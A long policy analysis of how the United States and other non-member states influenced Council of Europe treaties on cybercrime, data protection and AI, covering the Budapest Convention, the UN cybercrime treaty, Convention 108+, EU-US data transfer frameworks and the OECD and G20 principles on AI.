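With the second option, the EU and the United States did not have to renegotiate their privacy dispute. If French police send personal data to the FBI under the protocol, the Umbrella Agreement governs how the FBI may use it. Data sent from Japan to Costa Rica would come under the protocol's own rules unless the two countries had agreed otherwise.

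The Umbrella Agreement was designed for transfers between public authorities, but the protocol also lets an American prosecutor approach a company in Europe directly. The EU holds that these direct transfers need a further arrangement with the United States. According to the Council of Europe (2026), participants in a June 2026 meeting on the protocol likewise concluded that direct cooperation requires equivalent data protection.

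None of this has been fully tested, because the second protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force and by June 2026 had only four, from Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica. Another 48 states had signed but not ratified, including the United States, which signed on 12 May 2022, the day the protocol opened for signature. Governments were evidently more willing to agree to the design than to change their laws to carry it out.

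### The states that stayed out

Some governments objected to joining a treaty they had not helped to write. States in the Global South saw it as "in name and spirit a European convention", according to a description that Propp and Kennedy-Mayo quote. Four non-members had taken part in the drafting, but this did not answer the complaint because three of them were rich allies of Western Europe. Some former colonies also thought the treaty paid too little attention to state sovereignty.

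Taking part in the talks did not guarantee support either. South Africa helped to draft the Budapest Convention and signed it in 2001, but never ratified it because of concerns about sovereignty. Brazil had no part in the drafting. According to EU Cyber Direct, a project on European cyber diplomacy, it endorsed Russia's calls for a replacement when meeting with other large emerging economies. It then abstained in the 2019 UN vote on a rival treaty, but it began the process of joining the Budapest Convention that December and is now a party.

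Russia was the most important state that refused to join the treaty. It belonged to the Council of Europe from 1996 until 2022, so it had a vote in the Committee of Ministers when the committee adopted the text. The United States became a party even though it had no vote.

Russia's main stated objection was to Article 32, which lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees. Russia regarded this as a breach of sovereignty. Many parties wanted this power, and there is no good evidence that Russia would have joined if the United States had stayed away.

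### Russia's rival treaty

In October 2017, Russia sent UN members a draft cybercrime convention. Western governments resisted a universal treaty and encouraged states to join the Budapest Convention instead. In December 2019, Russia and several other authoritarian states proposed a UN General Assembly resolution to open negotiations. The United States and European governments opposed it, but it passed by 79 votes to 60.

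The Budapest Convention's entry rules gave Russia an opportunity to promote a UN treaty. To have a say in Strasbourg, a state had to accept a text that others had written and get every party's consent to join. At the UN, it could take part in negotiations from the start and vote. The veto that reassured American senators may therefore have made a UN treaty more attractive to some governments, although the disputes over sovereignty would have existed without it.

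The negotiations ran from 2022 to 2024. Western states lost another early vote, over who should chair the talks, but did much better on the text. At the last session, in August 2024, Iran, with Russian support, forced seven votes to try to defeat human rights safeguards. Only about twenty states sided with it each time, according to Propp and Kennedy-Mayo. The final text bars governments from reading the treaty as permission to suppress free expression and other fundamental freedoms, a provision absent from earlier UN crime treaties.

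The General Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus on 24 December 2024. The committee of parties to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention judged it "largely consistent" with that convention. The new treaty goes further in some respects, since it also covers crimes under other UN treaties when people commit them through computers. Russia got the universal treaty it had campaigned for, but much of the content resembles the Budapest Convention, which Russia had refused to join.

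Human rights groups still warned that the treaty could lend legitimacy to broad national cybercrime laws that governments already abuse, Tech Policy Press reports. Microsoft objected that the treaty's wording on unauthorised access could criminalise legitimate security work.

Seventy-two states signed the UN treaty at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. A year later, the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed 94 states and the EU as signatories, including 24 of the 46 Council of Europe members, as well as China, India, Russia and South Africa. But only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Tennant, who follows the process for a research organisation on organised crime, says talks on the treaty's rules of procedure have also stalled over whether outside groups may take part.

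The United States had not signed the treaty by October 2026. It did not block the consensus in 2024, but a Biden administration official told a UN committee that November that states must carry out the treaty with "robust domestic safeguards", TechCentral.ie reports. After the Hanoi ceremony, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime wrote that the United States had not ruled out signing later. The treaty closes for signature on 31 December 2026, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. Canada and Germany, two of Washington's closest partners, stopped waiting and signed in mid-2026.

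The rival UN treaty has not drawn states away from the Budapest Convention so far. More than ten states joined the convention during the UN talks, and many governments have signed both treaties. Competition may even have helped the convention, because it gave Western governments a reason to recruit new parties and pay for their training.

### A benefit that outsiders cannot copy

A government can use the Budapest Convention's list of crimes as a model for its own law without joining. The Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* reports that more than 164 countries have used the treaty as a guideline, checklist or model law, about twice the number of parties. But a country's own law cannot give it a right to evidence held abroad. If a prosecutor in Ghana, which is a party, needs an American company to preserve an account's data before it is deleted, the treaty gives her a contact point she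 can call at any hour and obliges the United States to help, subject to the permitted grounds for refusal. A prosecutor in a country outside the treaty has to rely on another agreement or on goodwill.

When the United States ratified the treaty in 2006, it already had the necessary laws, so it could gain new help from foreign police with little change to its laws. Other members gained access to evidence in America. Each new party made the treaty more useful to the others, because investigators could send requests to another country and criminals had fewer places to hide.

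This benefit has limits. Ireland signed in 2002 and still has not ratified, and the United States could get some of the same help through its bilateral treaties. The AI Convention offers much less of this benefit. Its parties must cooperate and exchange information, but ratification would not give a Canadian regulator a right to obtain records from an AI company in California. The treaty's main duties concern how a government protects people under its own jurisdiction, which it can do by passing a domestic law without ratifying.

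## Why did the data protection treaty go ahead without the United States?

The United States joined the cybercrime treaty partly to get evidence from abroad. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, also offered outsiders a practical benefit, because states that join it may not normally block the flow of personal data to one another on privacy grounds. American companies badly wanted data from Europe, but the United States never joined. Instead, it protected the flow of data first through the OECD and later through arrangements with the EU.

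### Two texts in one week

Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, and several other European countries had one by the end of the decade. Their governments feared that companies would escape these laws by moving files to "data havens", countries with weak rules or none. Some therefore required a licence to send personal data abroad.

Many Americans saw this as a threat to trade. Grossman (1982), in *Transborder Data Flow*, put US exports of computer and communications equipment alone at more than $12 billion a year. He had worked on information policy in the US health department, and he accepted that Europeans had real concerns about privacy, but he thought some of their laws also served to protect European industry. He quoted a Bank of America director who warned that "if we can't move information, we go out of business". Grossman worried most about laws that protected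 data on companies as well as people, because a firm might use them to inspect a competitor's files.

The OECD and the Council of Europe worked on data protection at the same time. The United States was a full member of the OECD, which was preparing non-binding Privacy Guidelines. It was only an observer in the Council of Europe, which was writing a binding treaty, as were Australia, Canada and Japan. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) records that ministers had told their experts to work closely with the OECD and its non-European members.

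Michael Kirby, the Australian judge who chaired the OECD's expert group, recalled in *The History, Achievement and Future of the 1980 OECD Guidelines on Privacy* (2010) that the American participants stressed the value of free data flows, while many Europeans remembered how officials had misused data. At one Paris conference, a man in the audience argued that Dutch identity cards of the 1930s had led to thousands of deaths during the war because they were hard to forge. He said that France had used a photograph pasted on cardboard, and that more people there had survived with false papers.

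The Council of Europe's ministers adopted Convention 108 on 17 September 1980, and the OECD adopted its Guidelines six days later. The treaty opened for signature the following January.

The American observers had less access to the drafting than their successors did in the AI talks. Between full meetings, experts from ten European countries worked out the treaty's general philosophy and details. The four non-European observers were not members of that group.

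The drafters still hoped that outsiders would join, so they left the word "European" out of the title. They also thought it unwise to rely only on the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because non-European states cannot join it. The main American fear was that the treaty would be used to erect trade barriers, and the explanatory report warns against reading it that way. The report doesn't show who asked for this warning, and European governments also wanted data to move freely among themselves.

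### What the two texts require

Bing (1984), in *The Council of Europe Convention and the OECD Guidelines on Data Protection*, found that the two texts define personal data identically and contain similar principles. For example, data should be accurate and relevant to a stated purpose, and people should be able to see and correct what an organisation holds about them. The texts differ more in what governments have to do about these principles.

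| Subject | OECD Guidelines (1980) | Convention 108 (1981) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A recommendation to OECD members | Binds states that ratify |
| Private companies | Covered, with encouragement for self-regulation | Covered, and voluntary codes alone are not enough |
| Enforcement | Governments should provide adequate sanctions and remedies | States must provide sanctions and remedies but choose the kind |
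| Data protection regulator | Not required | Not required, though each state must name a contact authority |
| Transfers between participants | Governments should avoid restrictions if the other country substantially follows the Guidelines | States may not block transfers on privacy grounds, with some exceptions |
| Transfers to other countries | Each government decides | Each state decides |
| Sensitive data | No list | Six categories, such as health and religion, need special safeguards |

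The Guidelines are weaker than Convention 108 on some points, but they go further on data collection. They recommend that organisations limit how much data they collect and, where appropriate, collect it with the person's knowledge or consent. Convention 108 requires only that organisations collect data fairly and lawfully.

The OECD Guidelines fit American law better in some places. Their explanatory memorandum, as Bing quotes it, sets out the view that no data are sensitive in themselves and gives US privacy legislation as an example. The Guidelines accordingly have no list of sensitive data. This does not prove that American delegates got the list removed, but Bing also notes that common law countries, which shared the American legal tradition, had more weight in the OECD than in the Council of Europe.

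The hardest part of Convention 108 for the United States was probably its treatment of companies. Congress had passed a Privacy Act for federal agencies in 1974 and separate laws for fields such as credit reporting, but no general law for the private sector. The treaty requires a state to have binding measures in force by the time it joins. The Council of Europe's drafters accepted industry codes as a useful addition but wrote that they were not enough by themselves. The AI Convention is much easier to meet on this point, since a state may use voluntary measures to address the risks from private companies.

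A state could have joined Convention 108 without regulating all its companies. Article 3 allowed it to exclude categories of files by declaration, as long as its own law did not yet regulate them. This opt-out was much like the one the European Commission later wanted for companies in the AI Convention. If a state used Article 3, however, the other parties could treat it as an outsider for the excluded data and block exports to it. If the United States had joined and excluded most company files, it would have lost the free flow of data that its companies wanted.

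The AI Convention has no such penalty. A state that chooses "other appropriate measures" for its companies has the same standing in the treaty as one that applies every chapter to them. Negotiators could hardly have copied the older treaty's design, because the AI Convention gives its parties no comparable benefit to withhold.

European governments could also do without the United States more easily in 1981 than in the AI talks. They wanted to control data leaving their own territory, which they could do at home, and the treaty was useful to them even if only Europeans joined. They were in no great hurry. By November 1982, thirteen states had signed but only Sweden had ratified, and the treaty did not take effect until 1985. Non-members could not ask to join until then, because only members could sign and outsiders needed an invitation.

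### How the United States kept the data flowing

The EU became much more important than the Council of Europe in 1995, when it adopted its Data Protection Directive. The Directive generally barred companies from sending personal data to a country outside the EU unless that country provided "adequate" protection. Once the Commission declares a country's protection adequate, data can move there without further permission.

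Governments that wanted European data now had to persuade the European Commission more than the Council of Europe. This weakened the case for joining Convention 108, because membership did not guarantee an adequacy decision. Mexico, Morocco and Senegal joined the treaty without getting one. Canada and Japan never joined, but the Commission found Canada adequate in 2001 (for commercial organisations) and Japan in 2019.

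The United States still had no general privacy law, so the two sides designed an arrangement for individual companies. Under Safe Harbor, which the Commission approved in 2000, an American company could promise publicly to follow a set of privacy principles and certify this each year to the US Department of Commerce. If it broke the promise, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deceiving consumers. Data could flow to a certified company even though American law as a whole did not meet the European test. The arrangement did not require a new law from Congress or a treaty approved by the Senate.

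The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems had complained about Facebook's data transfers to the United States after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The court objected that US security agencies could get broad access to the data and that Europeans had no effective legal remedy. Safe Harbor's 2016 replacement, Privacy Shield, put stricter duties on companies and created an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. The court struck down Privacy Shield too, in July 2020, because the surveillance laws were still too broad and the ombudsperson was not an independent court.

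The present arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. Companies certify themselves much as before. The main change is an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. It limits electronic surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and sets up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from abroad. The court is part of the executive branch rather than the judiciary, but its judges come from outside the government.

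Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, but the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. This was a better start than either predecessor had, but the court judged the framework only on the facts of July 2023. It therefore did not consider that in January 2025 the Trump administration had dismissed most members of a civil liberties board that helps to oversee the framework. Latombe then appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier arrangements.

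The EU got an American president to change the rules for his own intelligence agencies, which Convention 108 never did. It could do this because it controlled data transfers that American companies needed. But the president made the change by executive order, which a later president can withdraw. Companies also had to find another legal basis for their transfers at short notice twice in five years, and most turned to standard contract terms that the Commission had approved. A treaty might have been more stable, but it would have required changes in American law that Congress showed little sign of making.

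### The modernised treaty

The parties to Convention 108 began updating it while the EU was replacing its Directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Council of Europe's *Draft Explanatory report of the modernised version of Convention 108* (2013) dates the decision to update the treaty to September 2009. Ministers adopted the resulting protocol, which turns the treaty into "Convention 108+", on 18 May 2018, a week before the GDPR took effect.

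Convention 108+ is further from American law than the original convention was. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who has followed the treaty for years, called its draft "GDPR Lite". States can no longer exclude whole categories of data by declaration. Every state needs an independent data protection authority with real powers, a requirement that previously applied only to states that had joined a 2001 protocol. The parties can evaluate one another's laws. People also get some protection against automated decisions, including the right to have their views considered and to learn the reasoning behind the result.

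American observers and other non-members could comment during this work. Whatever they asked for, the new text did not relax the company duties that had made the original hard for the United States to accept. Voting members did not all agree either. The Council of Europe's *Draft explanatory report* notes that Russia, then a member, kept open the possibility of changing several articles.

The EU mainly needed a treaty that would not conflict with its own law. Convention 108 obliges its parties to let data flow to one another, but EU law allows this only where protection is adequate. Without an exception, the treaty might have required a French authority to allow a transfer to another party that the GDPR required it to block. Article 14 of Convention 108+ solves this by letting states restrict transfers if they are bound by common rules of a regional organisation, such as the EU.

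A country outside Europe that accepts the stricter treaty still has no guaranteed access to data from the EU. Joining gives it some help, because under the GDPR's preamble the Commission should take membership of Convention 108 into account when it assesses a country. The Council of Europe presents the new treaty as a bridge between different regions and legal systems, including the EU's rules on transfers. The treaty is useful to Uruguay, for example, which already has an adequacy decision and wants to keep it. It would be less useful to the United States, which has negotiated its own arrangement for receiving EU data.

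### Eight years without taking effect

Convention 108+ had not entered into force by mid-2026. At first, every party to the original treaty had to ratify it. Since October 2023, five years after it opened for signature, 38 ratifications have been enough to bring it into force, but only among the states that ratify. Moldova became the 34th on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no further ratification in November.

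The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* gives the position in July 2026:

| Group | Ratified | Signed only |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | 31 | 9 |
| States outside Europe | 3 (Argentina, Mauritius, Uruguay) | 2 (Cabo Verde, Tunisia) |

Russia also signed, but the Council has treated that signature as suspended since expelling Russia in March 2022. Six members, including Denmark, Turkey and Ukraine, have not signed.

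Most of the delay comes from EU states, which make up seven of the nine members that have signed but not ratified the treaty: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. All seven signed on the first day, and any four of them could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it. The GDPR already protects their residents, which may explain why they have not treated ratification as urgent. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway have chosen to apply the new rules provisionally.

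The original unanimity rule made the delay worse because a single party could have held up the changes for everyone for five years. The AI Convention also requires every party to accept an amendment before it takes effect, so wider membership could make that treaty harder to update.

Few states outside the Council of Europe have joined even the original Convention 108. Uruguay became the first non-European state to join in 2013, more than thirty years after the treaty opened for signature. Mauritius, Senegal, Tunisia, Cabo Verde, Mexico, Argentina and Morocco followed by 2019. None of the four non-European states that observed the drafting in the 1970s is among them. The cybercrime treaty, which opened twenty years later, has nearly five times as many parties from outside the Council.

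The non-member states that did join gained a larger role than observers have. Beatriz de Anchorena, who heads Argentina's data protection authority, chairs the committee of parties. In a speech quoted on the Council of Europe and EDPS's *Data Protection Day 2027* page, she urged the parties, including European governments, to commit to Convention 108+ because its ratification would open the door to other countries.

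### Why the standard spread further than the treaty

European data protection rules reached far more countries than Convention 108 did. Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data privacy laws in early 2023, about three times the treaty's 55 parties. Not all of these laws copy Europe's, but he had concluded a decade earlier that European standards were becoming the norm outside Europe.

Siegmann and Anderljung describe several ways EU rules spread beyond the EU. Some companies adopt them for their products worldwide. Governments may also copy an EU law because they expect it to be well made or want to spare their exporters from following two sets of rules. The EU can also reward countries for passing similar laws, and meeting its adequacy test brings a strong reward. A country that wants to process European customer data has a reason to write a law the Commission will accept, even if it has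 no interest in a Strasbourg treaty.

The OECD (2013) moved in the same direction when it revised its Guidelines, adding that governments should have authorities to enforce privacy law. The 1980 version had not mentioned such authorities. The United States could accept this addition because it already had the Federal Trade Commission.

A government may copy the GDPR because of both the EU's market power and the appeal of its ideas, so the two influences are hard to separate. Such laws also impose costs on countries with less money to enforce them. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite critics who argue that the European model fits poorly with the economies and social norms of many developing countries. Those countries had no seat in the EU institutions that wrote the GDPR, whereas a treaty at least gives the states that join it a vote on how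 it develops.

### "As applicable" in the AI Convention

The old division over data protection came up again in the AI talks. Of the eleven non-members that took part, only Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay were parties to Convention 108, and the negotiators had to decide how to mention a treaty that the other eight had not joined. The Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 has three versions of a paragraph for the preamble:

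- **Option A** mentions privacy and personal data protection "as conferred, for example, by" Convention 108.
- **Option B** recalls the right to private and family life, and a right to data protection "for Parties to" Convention 108.
- **Option C** recalls both rights "as applicable and conferred, for example, by" Convention 108.

Option B would have explicitly distinguished states that recognise a right to data protection under the treaty from states that do not. Option C allows the same difference but gives it less emphasis.

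The final preamble opens like Option A and takes its qualifier from Option C. It mentions people's privacy rights and the protection of their data "as applicable and conferred, for example, by" Convention 108 and its protocols. Unlike Options B and C, it does not call data protection a right. EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right separate from privacy, but American law does not, so the wording is easier for the United States to accept. It is also easier for Australia, Canada, Israel and Japan. The draft does not show which delegation wrote each option, and a member state may have proposed the compromise.

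A preamble guides how people interpret a treaty but creates no duties, so the article on privacy matters more. The last round of talks strengthened some of that article's language. The December draft left open whether states had to "ensure" protection or only "seek to ensure" it, but the Council of Europe's final text requires them to ensure it. The final article also expressly requires states to protect personal data, whereas the draft named only privacy and referred to data protection laws as a means of protecting it.

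The article still leaves each state's existing commitments largely in place. States must protect privacy and personal data "including through applicable domestic and international laws, standards and frameworks", and must provide safeguards in line with their legal obligations. For France, those include Convention 108 and the GDPR. The United States could point to its sector-specific laws and perhaps, since the article also mentions standards and frameworks, to the OECD Guidelines. If it ratified the AI Convention, it would have to protect personal data in its government's use of AI, but it would not have to adopt the European system it had declined to join since 1981.

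## How do states use the OECD and other forums to shape a treaty from outside?

A state without a vote at the Council of Europe may have one in another organisation, and wording from that organisation can end up in the Council's treaties. The AI Convention's definition of an AI system came almost word for word from the OECD, where the United States is a full member. Governments also use the G7, the G20 and trade threats to influence what other states will accept or enforce. The evidence for these routes is uneven because borrowed wording is much easier to trace than the effect of pressure on a government's decisions.

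### How the OECD makes a standard

The OECD has 38 members, 27 of which also belong to the Council of Europe. Under the OECD's 1960 founding convention, a recommendation needs the agreement of all members, though a member can abstain without stopping the others from adopting it. The United States can therefore block an OECD text, as can France or Luxembourg. At the Council of Europe, a US objection would not have prevented unanimity.

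The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the OECD AI Principles, is a political commitment and is not legally binding. The OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out, and non-members can adhere on the same terms as members. Brazil, which adhered in 2019, can support the text but cannot veto it, a position somewhat like that of the United States at the Council of Europe.

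The Principles took about a year to write. In May 2018, the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group, which had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The *List of participants in the OECD Expert Group on AI (AIGO)* includes officials from Russia and Singapore, neither of which belongs to the OECD. American companies contributed through the OECD's business advisory body, according to USCIB (2019), a US business association. USCIB welcomed the Principles as "not prescriptive".

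The experts' text then went to the committee of governments, which approved a draft in March 2019, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same division of labour across AI forums, where companies and civil society contribute to non-binding texts but states make the decisions.

### What the United States wanted in 2019

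The OECD committee agreed to form its expert group the same month the EU's GDPR took effect. *US to endorse new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (Delcker, 2019) reports that American officials were alarmed that the GDPR might become a global standard and stepped up their work with the OECD on AI. In *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (National Observer, 2019), an OECD official similarly explained that the United States wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology and worried that Europeans were becoming the world's rule-setters. Both articles quote the same senior OECD official, so they may not be independent.

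The American government's account is compatible with theirs. Alexander (2019), a Commerce Department official, wrote in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* that the OECD was a place where the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda".

This is good evidence of what the United States wanted, but not of what it changed. The Principles leave open whether AI needs binding rules, which suited the United States. But Anne Carblanc, who oversaw the work at the OECD, also thought it "completely premature" to decide whether and what to regulate, and she said the Americans had compromised throughout the talks. The published accounts do not identify any phrase that the United States added or removed.

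### How the text reached China

Forty-two countries adopted the Principles at the start: the OECD's 36 members at the time, and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since become members. According to the OECD (2024), the non-members that had adhered by December 2023 were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Hoxtell put the number of non-member adherents at ten in late 2025.

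China was not among the eight, but the OECD also planned to reach it through the G20. Delcker reported that officials hoped G20 members, including China, would support the Principles "in one form or another" at their 2019 summit in Osaka. G20 trade and digital ministers endorsed them on 9 June, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Later that month, the leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. Within six weeks of the OECD's decision, China had endorsed its principles without being a member.

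Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that the G20 version of the OECD's principles creates no legal obligation. There is also no evidence that it changed what China does. In 2019, MIT Technology Review's *America and its economic allies announce a democratic vision for AI* observed that the OECD's principles seemed to contrast with China's use of AI for face recognition and the surveillance of ethnic groups.

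OECD ministers revised the Principles on 3 May 2024, largely because of generative AI. They added text on misinformation and misuse, and said that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. They also added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. Seven weeks earlier, the treaty negotiators had finished a text that left out their draft article on health and the environment. Many of the same governments were involved in both, so some may have been willing to accept environmental language in a recommendation but not in a treaty.

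### One definition in three texts

The OECD's 2019 definition described a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives". The European Commission borrowed that phrase for its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but limited the Act to software built with listed techniques. The AI Convention's January 2023 draft instead referred to functions that would otherwise require human intelligence.

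The OECD's committee approved a new definition of "AI system" on 16 October 2023, and its Council adopted it on 8 November. The new definition no longer requires humans to define the system's objectives. It adds "content" to the list of outputs so that it clearly covers generative AI, and it accounts for systems that keep changing after release.

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and the treaty negotiators reached agreement the next day. Both texts use the new OECD definition with small changes. In all three, an AI system is machine-based, has explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. They differ as follows:

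| Element | OECD (November 2023) | AI Convention, Article 2 | EU AI Act, Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the outputs | "Can influence" physical or virtual environments | "May influence" them | "Can influence" them |
| Autonomy | A separate sentence notes that systems vary | The same separate sentence | Part of the definition: the system is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy |
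| Change after release | The same sentence notes that systems vary | The same | Part of the definition: the system "may" adapt |

The OECD's influence is proven in this case, because the Council of Europe's explanatory report says the drafters drew Article 2 from the OECD's revised definition of an AI system. The reasons it gives are the quality of the OECD's work and the wish to harmonise terms internationally. The report also credits recent OECD work for its list of the stages in an AI system's life, from planning to retirement.

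It is not clear how much of this was American influence. The OECD's members include 22 EU states, and the EU was finishing the AI Act while the OECD was revising its definition. According to Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation*, the OECD expected the EU to use the revised definition. European governments therefore had at least as much reason as the United States to care about the wording.

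### Why an agreed definition is hard to reopen

By the end of 2023, 30 of the Council of Europe's 46 members had adhered to the OECD Recommendation, some without belonging to the OECD. Nine of the eleven non-members of the Council in the treaty talks had also adhered, all except Uruguay and the Holy See. A delegation that wanted a narrower definition in the treaty would have had to explain why its government supported a broader one at the OECD. It would also have been asking companies and regulators to work with two meanings of the same term.

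A treaty's definition of AI determines which systems its later articles cover. If the definition leaves out simple scoring software, for example, a benefits agency has no duties under the treaty when it uses such software, however strict the other articles are. A state that is satisfied with the definition can focus on other disputes. The United States had a veto over this wording at the OECD in Paris, so it did not need one when the treaty was negotiated in Strasbourg.

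The advantage is limited because defining AI did not settle who would have to follow the rules, and the hardest dispute in the treaty talks was over whether they would cover private companies. The OECD's wording is also broad, so it did not exempt any large group of American products. The explanatory report allows states to make the definition more specific in their own law as long as they do not narrow its scope.

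UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics had the support of 193 countries, including China, at a time when the United States was not a UNESCO member. The treaty's drafters also took it into account, but they could not copy a definition of AI from it because UNESCO had deliberately avoided giving a single one.

### What the OECD asks of companies

In some ways, the OECD text demands more of companies than the treaty does. It calls directly on "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including those that deploy or operate the system, while the treaty imposes duties only on states. The table compares the two texts for companies not acting on behalf of a public authority.

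| Subject | OECD Recommendation | AI Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Information for people | Companies should give people harmed by an output the information to challenge it | Specifically required only if the state applies the treaty's full rules to companies |
| Risk management | Companies should manage risks at every stage of a system's life | The state must address the risks but chooses how |
| Records | Companies should keep data and decisions traceable | No specific duty if the state chooses other measures |
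| Legal force | None | Binds states that ratify |

Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant. Under the OECD Principles, the employer should give her enough information to challenge the result, but she cannot enforce this, and the treaty does not guarantee her that information either.

The OECD text could also affect how states carry out the treaty. Voluntary measures for companies can count as "appropriate measures", so a government could present a national code based on the OECD Principles as one of them. If the other Parties accepted the code, the non-binding Principles would help to define compliance with the treaty.

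In answer to a questionnaire that the OECD sent out in December 2023, some governments said it was hard to turn the Principles' general values into practical measures, and several thought regulation was needed as well. Only 17 of the 46 governments answered one of the questions, and only seven answered another.

### The G7, and a new use for the G20

The United States, Canada and Japan, three of the non-members in the treaty talks, belong to the G7, as does the United Kingdom, their main ally among the states with a vote. In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The treaty's explanatory report lists both among the texts the drafters took into account.

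The four governments could point to a recent voluntary text on companies that France, Germany and Italy had also endorsed. That would have been useful in that winter's argument over private companies, but no published account reports that they used it, so the G7's influence on that part of the treaty is only a plausible guess.

In 2026, the Trump administration used the G20 to discourage new AI regulators. A White House official said Washington would press other members not to create new oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). On 2 September, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina unanimously adopted the non-binding Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which the United States had proposed. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) called the agreement a win for the administration and Silicon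 Valley.

The text leaves governments more freedom than those reports suggest. Under it, they should use each sector's existing rules "where appropriate" (quoted in MeriTalk) and may introduce new ones for novel considerations (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). The ministers' wider statement, published by the G20, supports "sector-specific, risk-based approaches", and "risk-based" also describes the AI Act. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that countries would not have to harmonise their laws or standardise their regulators (Gökkoyun, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, 2026).

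The G20's Carolina Principles came too late to change the AI Convention's wording, but they could affect how states apply it. The treaty requires oversight of AI and lets a state give the job to an existing body. A government that does not want a new regulator can now cite the G20 to support that choice. There is no evidence yet that any government has dropped plans for a new regulator because of the G20 text. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen still had concerns about rogue AI models, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

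### China and others outside the room

China, which has no seat in the OECD or the G7, took no part in the AI Convention and has promoted its own proposals instead. In October 2023, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for all countries to have an equal say whatever their political system. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. None of these proposals was a draft treaty like the one Russia put forward in response to the cybercrime treaty.

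China also continued to sign general statements alongside the United States. In February 2026, both were among the 86 countries that endorsed a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

China then joined the consensus on the Carolina Principles. It could have refused, as it did with parts of a G20 finance statement at about the same time, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). Nine days after the agreement, a Chinese state news site published *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (申, 2026), a commentary whose headline accuses the United States of hiding its own interests in the Principles. TechRepublic's interpretation, that both powers benefit from light rules,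 would explain why China accepted a text that its own media criticised.

There is no evidence that China's proposals changed the wording of the AI Convention. China affected the talks indirectly, through its rivalry with the United States.

Many other countries had less influence than China. No state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia helped to negotiate the treaty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Cameroon and Ghana became observers in the committee only in 2025, after the text was final. The OECD did little to make up for this, since Egypt was the only African country to have adhered to its Principles by the end of 2023. Okolo and Raji warn that frameworks such as the OECD's are gaining momentum without most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

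### Trade pressure on EU digital rules

The EU could accept a flexible treaty because the AI Act would regulate companies in Europe anyway. If another state persuades the EU to delay or weaken the Act, people in Europe lose some protection, even though the treaty stays the same.

The United States has openly put pressure on the EU's digital rules. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that he considered unfair to American technology companies. In a joint statement that August, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would have made large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. The EU did not promise in the statement to change the AI Act.

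On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, by up to 16 months for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Five days later, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules.

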